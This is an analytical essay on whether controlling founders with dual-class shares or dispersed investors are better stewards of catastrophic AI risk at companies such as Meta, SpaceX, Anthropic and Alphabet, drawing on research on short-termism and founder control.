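# Whether a controlling founder is a better steward of AI risk than dispersed investors

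## Who controls the leading AI companies, and what the dispute is about

Most of the companies that build the strongest AI systems have outside shareholders, whose main power is to elect the board of directors. At several companies, a founder or a small group of founders holds enough votes to decide that election alone. Mark Zuckerberg does at Meta, and Elon Musk does at SpaceX, which he combined with the AI company xAI in 2026, as Wang reported for Reuters. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has written a form of founder control into the plans for its stock-market listing. At Microsoft and Amazon, by contrast, thousands of funds and individuals own the shares, and no single holder can decide a vote.

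Investors and scholars have argued about founder control for decades, mostly over whether it makes shareholders richer. But catastrophic AI risk, the chance that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, falls on everyone, not only on shareholders, and a few people inside the companies decide how much of it to take. The dispute over AI companies is whether those decisions are safer with a founder whom nobody can dismiss or with managers who answer to dispersed investors.

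### How a vote reaches a decision

Shareholders elect a company's directors, usually once a year, but do not vote on whether to release an AI model. The directors appoint the chief executive, set the chief executive's pay and can dismiss him or her. The chief executive runs the company, which includes deciding what to build and when to release it. Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), the document that a listed company sends shareholders before its annual meeting, shows a ballot of twelve director nominees, the choice of auditor and ten shareholder proposals. Such proposals are generally requests for a report or a change of policy, which the board may decline even if they pass.

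Dispersed investors therefore act indirectly. If they dislike how a company handles a danger, they can vote against directors and hope that the board then presses or replaces the chief executive. They can also nominate their own candidates, within limits. Under the rules in Amazon's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026), a group of up to twenty shareholders may place nominees on the company's ballot if together they have held 3% of the stock for three years. Those nominees may fill at most a fifth of the seats, which is two on a board of eleven or twelve.

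A controlling founder who also runs the company shortens this chain to almost nothing. Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive and holds most of its votes, so he elects the directors who have the authority to dismiss him. The directors keep their legal duties and can object or resign, but they cannot stay on the board if he wants to remove them.

### Votes without ownership

Founders rarely own half of a large company, because they sell shares to pay for its growth. They keep control through dual-class shares, a structure in which the founder holds stock that carries more votes per share than the stock sold to the public.

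In a company with 100 shares, a founder might own 13 shares with ten votes each, while other people own the remaining 87 with one vote each. The founder would then cast 130 of the 217 votes, or 59.9%. The founder's cash-flow rights, meaning the fraction of the company's profits and value that belongs to the founder, would be only 13%. The gap between the two percentages, about 47 percentage points here, is the control wedge.

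More generally, a founder who owns a fraction *s* of the shares, each with ten votes, holds 10*s* / (1 + 9*s*) of the votes. This is a majority when *s* is above one eleventh, or about 9.1%. The founder in the example could sell nearly a third of the stake and still have a majority, if the shares sold become ordinary one-vote shares, as they usually do. The example's numbers are close to Meta's. On 1 April 2026 Zuckerberg had 60.8% of the votes and about 13.5% of the stock, the latter calculated from the share counts in the company's proxy statement.

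Shares with no vote further widen the gap between ownership and control. Alphabet, the parent of Google, has three classes of stock, with ten votes, one vote and no vote per share. Its founders and other insiders hold most of the ten-vote class. According to the analysis *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), that class makes up 6.9% of the stock and 58.9% of the votes. If every voteless share carried one vote, the ten-vote class would lose its majority, falling to about 43% of the votes. Alphabet also pays employees in voteless stock, which dilutes the founders' ownership but not their voting power.

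The effect shows when the other shareholders object. At Alphabet's meeting in June 2026, a proposal to give every share an equal vote received 31.1% of the vote. The same analysis estimates that it would have received about 96% without the ten-vote shares, assuming all of those shares backed the board. Alphabet does not disclose how they voted, but even a generous correction would leave a large majority of outside investors against the structure. A proposal on Meta's dual-class structure received 26.5% in May, according to corpgov's *Meta AGM Results*. Outside investors plainly want more voting power, but these votes don't show whether they would use it to make AI safer.

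Dual-class share structures are becoming normal. *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites data from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of US companies that went public in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with roughly 10% over the previous 45 years.

### Who controls what

The table uses the latest figures for each company. Alphabet's votes come from Alphabet's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026). The investors who drafted the resolution in PRI's *Give Each Share an Equal Vote at Google Inc. (Alphabet Inc.)* put the two founders' ownership below 11%. For SpaceX, Fortune (2026) took Musk's votes from the amended listing documents, and the ownership figure is an earlier one from The Next Web's *SpaceX’s public IPO filing confirms Musk and insiders retain dominant voting control* (2026). Anthropic's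 row follows Lichtenberg's account of its October filing, and the ownership figure is a rough calculation from the share counts there. The last two rows rest on the ownership page *Microsoft Corporation (MSFT)* and on Star-Telegram's *Who owns Amazon?*

| Company | Who can decide a shareholder vote | Votes | Stock owned | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | 60.8% | about 13.5% | April 2026 |
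| SpaceX (owns xAI) | Elon Musk | 82.4% | about 42% before listing | June 2026; stock, April 2026 |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders together, though a separate trust elects most directors | 50.1% on listing | roughly 10% | October 2026 |
| Alphabet | Larry Page and Sergey Brin together | 52.7% | under 11% | April 2026 |
| OpenAI | No founder; the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints the directors | – | – | October 2025 |
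| Microsoft | Nobody; Vanguard is the largest holder | 9.7% | 9.7% | April 2026 |
| Amazon | Nobody; founder Jeff Bezos is the largest holder | about 9% | about 9% | May 2026 |

Meta and SpaceX are plain cases of founder control, with one person as majority voter, chairman and chief executive. Alphabet, Anthropic and Amazon fall between founder control and dispersed ownership. Page and Brin control Alphabet only while they agree, and they have left the job of chief executive to Sundar Pichai, who holds almost no votes. Anthropic's founders would win ordinary votes but could not choose most of the board. Bezos has no veto at Amazon, but he is its executive chair and owns more of it than any fund does.

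### The argument over SpaceX

SpaceX's listing in 2026 prompted arguments from both sides. Open MIC, which campaigns on the governance of technology companies, set out the critics' case in a brief, *The Case Against Multi-Class Share Structures for AI* (20 May 2026). Its main complaint is that no one except Elon Musk can fire him as chief executive of SpaceX. Open MIC warns against leaving AI to a few "founder kings" who answer neither to investors nor to the public. It argues that at social media companies, founders whom investors could not control made decisions that led to real harm and poor returns. It adds that investors have the most leverage before a listing, while a company still wants their money and has not settled its share structure.

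The Council of Institutional Investors, which has long opposed dual-class shares, wrote to SpaceX the following month. CII (2026) objected that buyers of the public shares would have "little or no voice" in the company even as their economic stake grew.

The strongest form of the critics' case, applied to AI, is that anyone can misjudge a danger that has never occurred, and founder control removes the checks that could stop a resulting bad decision. Under dispersed ownership, a chief executive has to persuade a board, and the board has to face shareholder votes, so at least two groups can stop the decision. If a controlling founder is wrong about the risk, or cares more about winning, everybody bears the consequences and nobody inside the company has the power to correct the mistake.

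Defenders of founder control argue that visionary founders need insulation from the stock market's short-term pressure. Reuters' *From Meta to SpaceX* (2026) summarizes this argument, and Sonnenfeld and Tian, two management scholars at Yale, make it at length in a commentary for Fortune, *SpaceX’s supervoting shares put a decades-old governance debate back in play* (2026). Critics say that a founder who sells stock but keeps the votes has less and less to lose from bad decisions. Sonnenfeld and Tian reply that Adolf Berle and Gardiner Means, whose 1932 book the critics like to cite, instead feared ownership so scattered that a hired manager with no stake could run the company for personal benefit. They argue that a controlling shareholder solves this problem, since such a person usually remains the largest individual owner by far, with a fortune and a reputation tied to the company.

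This answer is good where a controller oversees a hired manager, as Page and Brin can at Alphabet, but much weaker at Meta or SpaceX, where the controller also manages the company.

Sonnenfeld and Tian's best example is Alphabet. They write that Wall Street analysts pressed the company for years to cut "science projects" such as its AI laboratory DeepMind, but the founders, protected by their votes, kept funding them. The defence of founders as guardians against AI risk extends this reasoning to decisions about releasing models. A company that holds back a finished model loses revenue at once, while the benefit of avoiding a disaster never appears in its accounts. Investors may punish the delay, and directors who depend on their votes may replace the chief executive who ordered it. A founder with a majority of the votes can keep holding the model back even if the share price falls.

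Investors may value a company less because of such commitments. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, legally required to weigh responsible AI development against shareholders' interests. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that this could lead some investors to discount the stock. That was a journalist's forecast, made months before Anthropic published its filing, not a measurement of how caution affects the company's valuation.

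Alphabet's founders, however, used their freedom to spend more on AI, and sooner, than investors wanted, which does not show caution. Sonnenfeld and Tian count this as a success because Alphabet is now at the front of what they call an arms race. Meta's board likewise defends the company's share structure by saying it lets Meta "focus on the long term", in the same proxy statement that describes the pursuit of "personal superintelligence". A founder who is insulated from investors can move either more slowly or faster than they want.

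Sonnenfeld and Tian concede that dual-class shares are wrong for most companies and that the results tend to be either great success or ruin. They attribute some of the ruin to ageing founders who will not leave and controllers who spend heavily on glamorous passions outside their expertise. They add that the worst corporate collapses, from Enron to Lehman Brothers, came almost entirely at companies that were private or had a single class of stock. That proves little, since most companies have had a single class. Two of their examples, the crypto exchange FTX and the blood-testing company Theranos, were private companies firmly controlled by their founders, so they fit the critics' case better.

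### What makes a steward better

Much of the research on this long-running dispute measures returns, and the results are mixed. Reuters cites one study in which dual-class companies in a broad US index outperformed the rest over five and ten years, and another in which the premium that investors pay for such companies becomes a discount some seven to nine years after listing. Neither finding shows whether a founder makes AI less dangerous.

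A better steward of AI risk makes decisions that lower expected catastrophic harm, which is the probability of each disaster the company could cause multiplied by its severity, added up over all such disasters. Lowering that harm can reduce shareholder returns. Suppose that delaying a model costs a company $5 billion and lowers the chance of a $10 trillion catastrophe by a tenth of a percentage point. The delay prevents $10 billion in expected harm to the world. But shareholders can lose no more than the company is worth. If that is $1 trillion, the delay saves them about $1 billion in expected losses and leaves them $4 billion worse off. A good steward would therefore delay the model even though a manager who served only shareholder returns would release it.

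The comparison is also relative, so a founder might do better than dispersed investors would have done in the same company and still run far too much risk. A company can also lower its risk with little sacrifice, by fixing a flaw that customers would have complained about anyway, but this is not evidence about who should be in charge. The informative cases are safety decisions that give up revenue, market position or time, such as delaying or withholding a model. Shareholders' interests conflict with everyone else's only in these cases, so only here can protection from shareholders make a difference.

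Four questions follow for each founder:

1. What power does the founder hold? Votes are the start of the answer. It also matters who chooses the board, whether co-founders must agree, and whether anyone else can stop a release.
2. What does the founder believe about the risk? Someone who thinks catastrophe unlikely has no reason to spend a protected position on preventing it, and may sincerely use it to go faster.
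3. What costly caution has the founder shown? A public warning costs little. A withheld product or a refused contract has a price, and the size of that price is some guide to how firmly the founder holds the belief.
4. Which warnings did the founder override? A founder who hears an objection from staff or directors and goes ahead anyway may turn out to be right. What counts is who gave the warning, what they knew at the time, and whether anybody had the standing to insist.

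## Whether stock-market pressure cuts long-term spending, and whether it would cut safety

Defenders of founder control assume that investors push managers to sacrifice long-run value for near-term results, which economists call short-termism. If investors exert little such pressure, shielding a founder from them achieves little. Even strong pressure matters for AI risk only if it leads managers to cut safety work, which differs from the research and equipment spending that economists have studied.

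### Why managers cut good spending when nobody is fooled

*Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) identified a flaw in an argument that had led many economists to doubt that short-termism made sense. The argument was that a share price reflects a company's whole expected future, so the price should fall if a manager sacrifices next year's profits to raise this year's.

In Stein's model, outsiders see a company's earnings but not all of the spending behind them. The manager cares about long-run earnings and also about today's share price, perhaps because he or she will soon sell some stock, or because the company may face a takeover or need to issue new shares. To raise this year's earnings, the manager can skip spending that outsiders cannot see, such as wages for extra customer service staff. The company then loses more in next year's earnings than it saved.

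An example with invented numbers shows why the manager does this anyway. A company would naturally earn about $100 million a year and pays all of it out as dividends. Investors want a 10% return. The manager owns 1% of the stock and is about to sell a tenth of that holding. Earnings vary from year to year, so investors treat only a fifth of any surprise as permanent.

1. The manager skips $10 million of unseen spending. The least valuable items would have brought in $1.10 next year for each dollar spent, and the most valuable $1.47. Next year's earnings fall by $12.8 million.
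2. The manager does the same every year. Each year's earnings gain $10 million from new cuts and lose $12.8 million from the previous year's, so the company reports about $97.2 million instead of $100 million.
3. Investors understand the manager's incentives. They add the missing $2.8 million back and correctly work out that the company's natural earnings are $100 million.
4. Suppose that the manager then behaves well for one year and restores the spending. Reported earnings drop to $87.2 million. Investors cannot see the reason, add back the usual $2.8 million and conclude that natural earnings have slipped to $90 million. They now expect $2 million less every year, which takes $20 million off the company's value.

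A manager who forgoes the cuts for one year loses $100,000 in dividends and $20,000 on the shares sold. The remaining shares earn an extra $115,500 the following year, worth $105,000 today. That leaves the manager $15,000 worse off, so the manager keeps cutting, although the cuts lower earnings by $2.8 million a year and deceive nobody. Stein compares this to a prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would gain if managers reported honestly and investors believed them, but once investors believe the reports, a manager can profit by inflating them.

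The general rule needs three quantities: the return *r* that investors want, the fraction *π* of the manager's shares that he or she will soon sell, and the weight *α* that investors give to current earnings when they forecast future ones. The manager keeps cutting until the last dollar saved costs the company this much next year:

(1 + *r*) / (1 − *π*) × (1 + *πα* / *r*)

In the example this is 1.1 / 0.9 × 1.2, or about 1.47. The manager requires a 47% return on unseen spending, while the shareholders would accept 10%. If *π* is zero, the formula gives 1.10, and the manager cuts only spending that returns less than the shareholders' 10%.

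A founder with a majority of the votes has a lower *π* than most managers, because nobody can take over the company without the founder's consent. Stein points out that a company with plenty of cash has much the same protection as one with takeover defences, because it doesn't have to impress investors before selling them new shares. But an AI company that must raise billions of dollars from outsiders still depends on their opinion, no matter how many votes its founders hold.

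Two implications of Stein's model bear on AI. First, managers cut spending that outsiders cannot identify, but not spending on visible plant. Second, stock-market pressure is weaker at young companies whose future depends on products that do not exist yet, because investors can learn little about them from current earnings.

### Managers close to a target or a payday

Executives admit to the behaviour Stein described. Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005), in *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, surveyed and interviewed more than 400 of them, and 78% admitted to sacrificing long-term value to smooth earnings. They preferred cutting actual spending to adjusting the accounts within the rules. The survey went out in late 2003, according to *Three of Four Financial Executives Willing to Sacrifice Shareholder Value*, from Duke's Fuqua School of Business. The Enron scandal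 had recently made creative accounting dangerous, which may explain the preference. The 78% figure counts executives and doesn't measure how much value they sacrifice.

Share sales offer a better test than opinions, because a chief executive gains most from a high price when about to sell. But executives choose when to sell, and may sell because they know business is getting worse. *Equity Vesting and Investment* (Edmans, Fang and Lewellen, 2016) avoids this problem by using vesting dates, when executives become free to sell stock the company granted them earlier. Boards mostly set these dates years ahead, so they should have little to do with how business is going when they arrive.

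In quarters when one standard deviation more of their equity vested, chief executives sold about $140,000 more stock. Annualized growth in research and capital spending was lower by 0.2% of the company's assets, or about 11% of the average investment rate. Companies were also more likely to issue good news about upcoming earnings in those quarters, and the executives' sales clustered just after the announcements.

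This is good evidence that pay affects investment, but weaker evidence that the cuts do harm, because managers might have been cutting wasteful spending. Edmans and colleagues looked for other signs of a push for efficiency, such as lower operating costs, and found none. Still, Edmans (2019), in *The long term consequences of short term incentives*, concedes that it is hard to show that such cuts erode long-term value. The effect of pay on investment was also generally weaker at larger companies and at those with more large shareholders.

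Terry (2023), in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism*, studied a different temptation to cut long-term spending, which arises when a company's profits are close to Wall Street analysts' forecasts. The data covered about 1,500 large US companies from 1990 to 2018. Suspiciously many companies landed just above the forecast and few just below it. Research and development (R&D) spending grew 4.4 percentage points less at companies that just met the forecast than at those that just missed it. The number of new patents they obtained also grew more slowly over the next four years. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference.

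That pattern fits Stein's prediction about visible plant, but accounting rules offer a simpler explanation. A US company subtracts R&D from its profits at once but spreads the cost of equipment over many years, so cutting equipment does little to raise this year's profit. Managers had reason to care about that profit, since those who just missed a forecast earned less and left their jobs more often, and their companies' shares did worse. Terry does not attribute these gaps to meeting or missing the forecast, because companies that just meet one may differ in other ways. Terry instead treats the gaps as signs of manipulation and uses them to estimate a model of the whole economy.

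The model's result complicates both sides of the argument over founders. Short-term pressure raises the value of the average company by about 1%, because managers enjoy running big research programmes and would otherwise spend too much on them. Shareholders therefore have good reason to want the pressure. But it also lowers social welfare by about 1% and slows growth by 0.05 percentage points a year, because much of the benefit of research goes to other companies and to customers.

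In Terry's model, relaxing stock-market pressure helps the public only because managers like to spend on research, which happens to benefit outsiders. This matters for AI safety because a manager who preferred larger data centres or faster releases would use the same freedom to pursue those.

### What a stock-market listing changes

Another way to measure the effect of market pressure is to compare companies that face it with companies that do not. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2014) uses anonymous accounts of private US companies to compare them with listed companies of similar size in the same industry. Between 2002 and 2011, private companies' yearly additions to buildings and equipment averaged 6.8% of total assets, against 3.7% for listed companies. Private companies also raised their investment about four times as much as listed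 ones when their sales grew. The gap was widest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, and vanished where they don't react at all. Mere caution or laziness would not explain this pattern, because it should produce a gap in every industry.

The study is among the best evidence for short-termism, but it has little bearing on the largest AI companies. Most of the listed companies in the matched sample were small. Asker and colleagues found that the largest tenth of all listed companies, the group to which Meta, Alphabet and Microsoft belong, responded more strongly to growth opportunities than the private companies did.

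Their data also left out R&D. A study of US tax returns that included it reached the opposite result. *Do Public and Private Firms Invest Differently?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) reports that listed companies put about 9 percentage points more into long-term investment than private ones, and 11 points more into R&D, after allowing for differences in size and age. Both studies may be right about what they measured, but the tax-return study is more relevant to AI, where research is a large part of the business.

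Spending more on research does not guarantee better research. Bernstein (2015), in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?*, compared companies that listed with companies that filed to list and then withdrew. Companies often withdrew because the NASDAQ index fell soon after they filed, which has nothing to do with how good their scientists were. Andrews (2013), who described the study for Stanford's business school, reports that the average number of citations to a company's patents fell by about 40% in the five years after listing. Inventors became about 18% more likely to leave, and the quality of patents by those who stayed fell by 48%. The companies that remained private continued as before.

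Part of the decline has nothing to do with impatient investors, because a listing makes inventors rich and shrinks their share of whatever they invent next. But Bernstein also found that the decline was much smaller where the chief executive chaired the board and so had more freedom to resist investors. Of the results here, this is the closest to founder control, but the two still differ considerably because a chief executive who chairs the board can lose a shareholder vote.

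A listing brings in money as well as pressure, and the money may matter more. *Access to Capital and the IPO Decision* (Almazan, Swem and colleagues, 2025) used detailed supervisory data on private US companies and found that those that went public then raised their investment relative to those that stayed private, and borrowed from more lenders on better terms. Companies with large investment needs were also more likely to list, and the AI developers now approaching the market fit that description fairly well.

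### Investors who support long projects

Some shareholders seem to encourage long-term work. In *Innovation and Institutional Ownership*, Aghion, Van Reenen and Zingales (2013) followed about 800 large US companies through the 1990s. An extra ten percentage points of ownership by institutions, such as pension and mutual funds, was associated with about 7% more patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them. Joining the S&P 500 index also raised a company's institutional ownership, for reasons largely unrelated to its research, and patents rose then too.

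Aghion and colleagues explain this through managers' fear of dismissal. Ambitious research often fails through bad luck, and managers who expect to be blamed will avoid such research. Investors who watch a company closely can tell bad luck from bad management. Consistent with this, chief executives were less likely to lose their jobs after profits fell when institutions owned more of the company. On this account, attentive shareholders provide some of the protection that founders seek through extra votes.

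Funds that hold a broad slice of the market and rarely trade were an exception. Their ownership had no association with innovation, perhaps because they gather less information about managers. This matters for the companies in this dispute because Vanguard, Microsoft's largest shareholder, is best known for such funds. None of this evidence is directly about caution, either. An investor who can see why a promising drug failed might be no better than anyone else at judging whether an unreleased model was too dangerous to sell.

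In *Stock Market Short-Termism's Impact* (2020), the legal scholar Mark Roe doubts that short-termism does much damage to the economy as a whole. If it did, he argues, American research spending should be falling, and American companies should be investing less than companies in countries with less demanding stock markets. Research spending has risen steadily. Capital spending has weakened, but it has done so across the developed world, including in Germany and Japan. When Roe wrote, the five most valuable American companies were Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google and Microsoft, and investors had plainly not punished them for thinking ahead.

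Roe accepts that some listed companies are too short-term, but argues that others make up for them, since a rival or a start-up can pursue a promising line of research that one company neglects. *Stock Market Short-Termism* (Roe, 2022) adds that findings about particular groups of companies, such as those whose executives have stock about to vest, need not add up to an effect on the whole economy. Steven Kaplan, a finance professor writing for Chicago Booth, is also sceptical. Kaplan does not dispute that 78% of executives would give up long-term value for smooth earnings, but replies that short-term pressure can also make companies more efficient.

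These are strong replies to the claim that the stock market is ruining the economy, but weaker replies to worries about catastrophic AI risk. A start-up can pick up a research project that Microsoft drops, but if Microsoft skips safety tests on its own model, the start-up cannot run them instead. If one developer releases something disastrous, the care that five others took will not undo the harm. The average across the economy is a sensible measure for research, but the risk of catastrophe may depend most on the least careful of the capable companies. So even if Roe is entirely right about R&D, short-termism at a single AI company could still be dangerous.

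### From research to safety

Research and safety work both cost a company money now and benefit it later, but they differ in who gets most of the benefit. A successful research project usually brings the company new products, even if competitors learn from it too. When a company prevents a catastrophe, most of the people it saves are not its customers or shareholders, and they will never know that it saved them.

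In Stein's example, a manager under stock-market pressure rejected any spending that investors could not see if it returned less than 47%, while a patient owner would have accepted anything above 10%. If a model-testing programme returned 20% to the company through fewer embarrassing failures and lawsuits, the pressured manager would cut it and the patient owner would keep it, so protection from the stock market does some good. But the patient owner would also reject a programme that returned 4% to the company and prevented enormous losses to strangers, because even in the long run the company could earn more elsewhere.

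Much ordinary safety work probably resembles the first programme. Customers dislike chatbots that leak their data or give dangerous advice, and a company that expects to be around in ten years will want to fix these problems. Work on catastrophic risk looks more like the second, since so little of the loss would fall on shareholders. Patience alone will not produce enough of it. In *Missing the Target*, Roe similarly distinguishes harm caused by distorted time horizons from harm caused by companies' selfishness, which leads even a company with a long horizon to push costs onto other people.

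To be a better steward, a founder must therefore be both patient and willing to spend shareholders' money, including his or her own, for the benefit of outsiders. Protection from investors allows a founder to do this but does not make it likely.

Where a founder is willing to fund safety, protection from stock-market pressure could be valuable, because a manager trying to reach a profit target would find it easier to save on safety staff than on data centres. Safety researchers' salaries, like other research costs, are deducted in full from this year's profit, while the cost of a data centre is spread over many years. Outsiders would also struggle to notice a cut. Terry observes that the standard database of company accounts does not break R&D down, so a company could move people from safety to product development without changing any figure that an investor normally sees.

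On the other hand, dismissing a safety team would hardly move the earnings of the largest companies, because the team costs very little beside the tens of billions of dollars they spend on data centres. Withholding a finished model costs more in lost revenue, and here Stein's trap looks more serious. Investors see that revenue is missing, but they cannot easily tell whether the company has built something powerful and judged it unsafe or has failed to build anything. A chief executive can explain the delay, but one whose project had failed could give the same explanation. Some of the missing revenue will therefore look permanent to investors, the share price will fall, and a manager who depends on that price will have a reason to release the model.

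This is the best argument for insulation from stock-market pressure that the research on short-termism supports. It is still an inference from a model of ordinary businesses, because the empirical studies measured equipment, patents and research budgets and did not examine decisions to withhold a product.

### What investors reward at AI companies

Investors have been willing to pay for AI companies' build-out even though the costs come early and the returns are uncertain, which would be hard to explain if they were simply impatient. They have reacted less to the size of the spending than to whether they could see revenue coming from it.

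On 29 October 2025 Meta told investors that its capital spending would grow notably more in 2026 than it had in 2025, and reported a one-off tax charge of almost $16 billion. Its shares fell by about 11% the next day. Alphabet also raised its spending forecast on 29 October, and its shares rose. Three months later Meta put its 2026 capital spending at $115 billion to $135 billion, up from roughly $72 billion in 2025. This time it also reported strong advertising sales, and its shares rose by about 10%. Microsoft reported record capital spending and slower cloud growth the same evening as Meta, and its shares fell by about 10%.

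A one-day share-price move can reflect several pieces of news, and these four do not amount to a study. But they count against the idea that investors punish spending simply because it is long-term. Investors accepted heavy spending at Alphabet and, by January, at Meta, when growth seemed likely to pay for it.

Share prices tend to rise when companies announce new investment, but short-termism may still be present. Stein explained why in 1989, in reply to economists who had cited these rises. A manager under pressure approves only projects with very high returns, so each announcement is especially good news to investors, even while other good projects go unfunded. Announcements also concern spending that outsiders can see, so the reaction to a new data centre doesn't show what happens to a testing programme that nobody outside the company knows about.

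Patient investors may not be much help to a company deciding whether to hold back a model. They tolerate losses because they hope for a larger business later, but a withheld model brings in no revenue, and it won't lead to that larger business if a competitor releases something similar. So the pressure on AI companies to move fast can come from long-term shareholders who want a share of a huge future market.

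Meta also shows how a founder can be insulated from stock-market pressure. After the October fall cut the company's value by roughly a tenth in a day, Zuckerberg, whom shareholders could not vote out, planned a much larger budget.

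## The theory that founders need protection to pursue a vision outsiders cannot judge

A founder may need protection even from patient investors, because they may disagree about whether a plan will work and the founder may have no way to convince them. The law professors Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani based a theory of founder control on this kind of disagreement. Their argument also covers a decision to hold back a dangerous AI model, if that decision is the same kind of plan.

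### Why founders want control

Goshen and Hamdani (2016), in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision*, ask why founders keep control of a company, which is expensive, when they could sell most of their stock, spread the money over many investments and draw a salary as chief executive. The usual explanation was that they recover the cost through private benefits of control that other shareholders do not share, such as favourable deals, jobs for relatives or political influence. But controlling shareholders are also common in countries like the United States, where the law makes it fairly hard to exploit other shareholders.

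Goshen and Hamdani's own explanation is idiosyncratic vision, a founder's belief about how to create value that outsiders cannot verify or do not share. The founder expects the plan to earn more than the market return but cannot prove it. Explaining it fully might reveal it to competitors, or the founder may have little evidence to offer beyond experience and conviction. Even a plan without an invention can count, such as opening a shoe shop on a street that already has ten because the founder is sure of running it better.

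When the product is late or worse than promised, investors cannot tell whether the founder is incompetent, unlucky or close to success. They know that a founder might ask for more time even if the business were doomed. If they have the votes, they may close the project or replace the founder, sometimes too early. A contract cannot prevent this, because nobody can list every setback in advance and say how much patience each deserves. So the founder keeps control, and in return the investors receive their proportional share of whatever the business earns.

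Investors controlled Henry Ford's first car company and wanted to start selling, while he wanted to perfect the design. They shut the company down. Investors replaced him at his second company, and he kept control of his third, the Ford Motor Company. But the investors who replaced him renamed the second company Cadillac and successfully produced the car he had designed. Goshen and Hamdani accept that founders are not always right.

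### A project that pays in its fifth year

Suppose a founder owns 20% of a company developing a new battery. The work costs $50 million a year for three years and $150 million a year for the next two, or $450 million in all. If the battery works, it brings in $1.2 billion at the end of the fifth year. If it fails, it brings in nothing. At the start, everyone puts the chance of success at 50%. The average payoff is therefore $600 million, which is more than the project costs if we ignore interest.

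The company misses its targets three years running. Investors know that one in five sound projects starts this badly, compared with four in five hopeless ones. They first gave the project even odds, so they now put its chance of success at 20%. Finishing would cost another $300 million for an expected return of $240 million, so they want to stop. The founder has traced all three failures to one faulty material, has found a replacement and puts the chance of success at 60%, which raises the expected return to $720 million.

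If the investors have the votes, they close the project, and nobody finds out whether the founder was right. If the founder has the votes, the work continues, and if the battery succeeds in year five, the investors receive $960 million and the founder $240 million, in proportion to their shares. The investors are richer because they could not close a project they honestly thought should be closed.

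Google's founders described a real delay of about this length when they explained to shareholders in 2011 why they wanted to keep control. The first Android phone took more than three years to ship, and Android took another three years to become widely used.

The investors in the example were being reasonable, though. If ten companies were in the same position, the 20% estimate implies that two would succeed. If all ten founders continued, they would spend $3 billion and earn $2.4 billion. If only the two with sound projects continued, they would spend $600 million and earn the same $2.4 billion, a gain of $1.8 billion. That gain would disappear if six of the eight founders with hopeless projects also continued. Founder control therefore helps investors only if enough founders recognize that their projects will fail and stop, which overconfident people tend not to do.

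### What founders owe in return

Goshen and Hamdani would let a controlling founder decide how the company makes money, but not take more than a proportional share of it. They consider a founder who owns 60% of one company and all of another, which makes a component that the first company needs. If the first company overpays by $10 million, the founder loses $6 million as its shareholder and gains $10 million as owner of the supplier. The other shareholders lose $4 million. Yet the founder may sincerely believe that the component is essential, and shareholders with a veto could block an honest plan. Goshen and Hamdani would therefore generally let a court judge whether the price was fair.

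They also want founders to own a large part of the company they control, because a founder with 80% of the stock can take value only from the holders of the other 20%. They therefore favour a founder who holds a majority of ordinary one-vote shares. They think dual-class shares give founders as much freedom but expose investors to more self-dealing and worse management. This weakens the theory's support for Zuckerberg's position, since he controls Meta with about 13.5% of its stock.

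Proportional sharing also distinguishes an idiosyncratic vision from private benefits of control. A successful vision raises the value of every share equally, but only the founder gets the fame, pride or political power that comes with it. A founder's motives are harder to separate in practice, because someone who wants to be remembered for building the first superhuman AI may also sincerely expect it to be profitable.

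Goshen and Hamdani would give founders almost complete freedom as long as they do not enrich themselves at the other shareholders' expense. They think courts should stay out of decisions that involve no such self-dealing, even when every other shareholder thinks the founder is "hopelessly wrong". They are also wary of rules that require more independent directors, because a founder who cannot convince investors may be no better at convincing a sceptical board. Their position has a drawback for AI, where an independent board might be the only body inside the company able to question a release.

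### Whether the founder's advantage fades

Bebchuk and Kastiel (2017), in *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock*, accept that a founder may be the best person to run a company when it lists. But that advantage tends to shrink as the founder ages and the industry changes, while the extra votes remain. Founders also often sell stock, so more of the cost of their mistakes falls on other people. A founder who has become the wrong person for the job still has little reason to give up control, because most of the gain would go to other shareholders and the founder would lose all the private benefits. Bebchuk and Kastiel propose that dual-class structures expire after a fixed period, such as ten or fifteen years, unless shareholders unconnected with the controller vote to extend them.

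Goshen (2019), in *Against Mandatory Sunset for Dual Class Firms*, replied that vision does not pay off on a fixed schedule. Steve Jobs produced the iPhone long after Apple listed, and Tim Cook, who was not a founder, created even more value afterwards. Goshen also cites a finding that the best-performing 4% of listed companies account for the entire net gain of the US stock market since 1926, while the rest together did no better than government bills. If a time limit destroyed even a few such companies, the loss could outweigh the benefit of disciplining many bad managers. *The Undesirability of Mandatory Time-Based Sunsets in Dual Class Share Structures* (2019) also objects to compulsory limits, arguing that founders and investors should be free to settle these terms themselves.

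Apple is an awkward example for this theory. It has a single class of stock, and Jobs had to leave in 1985 after its board rejected his plans. His return and Cook's success suggest that vision can emerge late, but also that it doesn't require shares with extra votes. If a successor can have the vision, there is little reason to leave control with the founder for life.

The evidence on company values leans towards Bebchuk and Kastiel. *The Governance of Dual-Class Firms* (Adams and Ferreira, European Corporate Governance Institute review, September 2026) describes a study by Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste that paired each of 563 dual-class companies with a similar single-class one. Relative to their assets, the dual-class companies were worth about 14% more at the end of the year they listed, but less from the seventh year. The early premium appeared in companies with founders under 49 in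 top positions, and the later discount in those where the gap between controllers' share of votes and share of equity had widened. Only about 18% of the dual-class companies gave up their structure within nine years. Companies choose their own share structures, so these results do not prove that extra votes caused the change in relative value.

### Dual-class research in 2026

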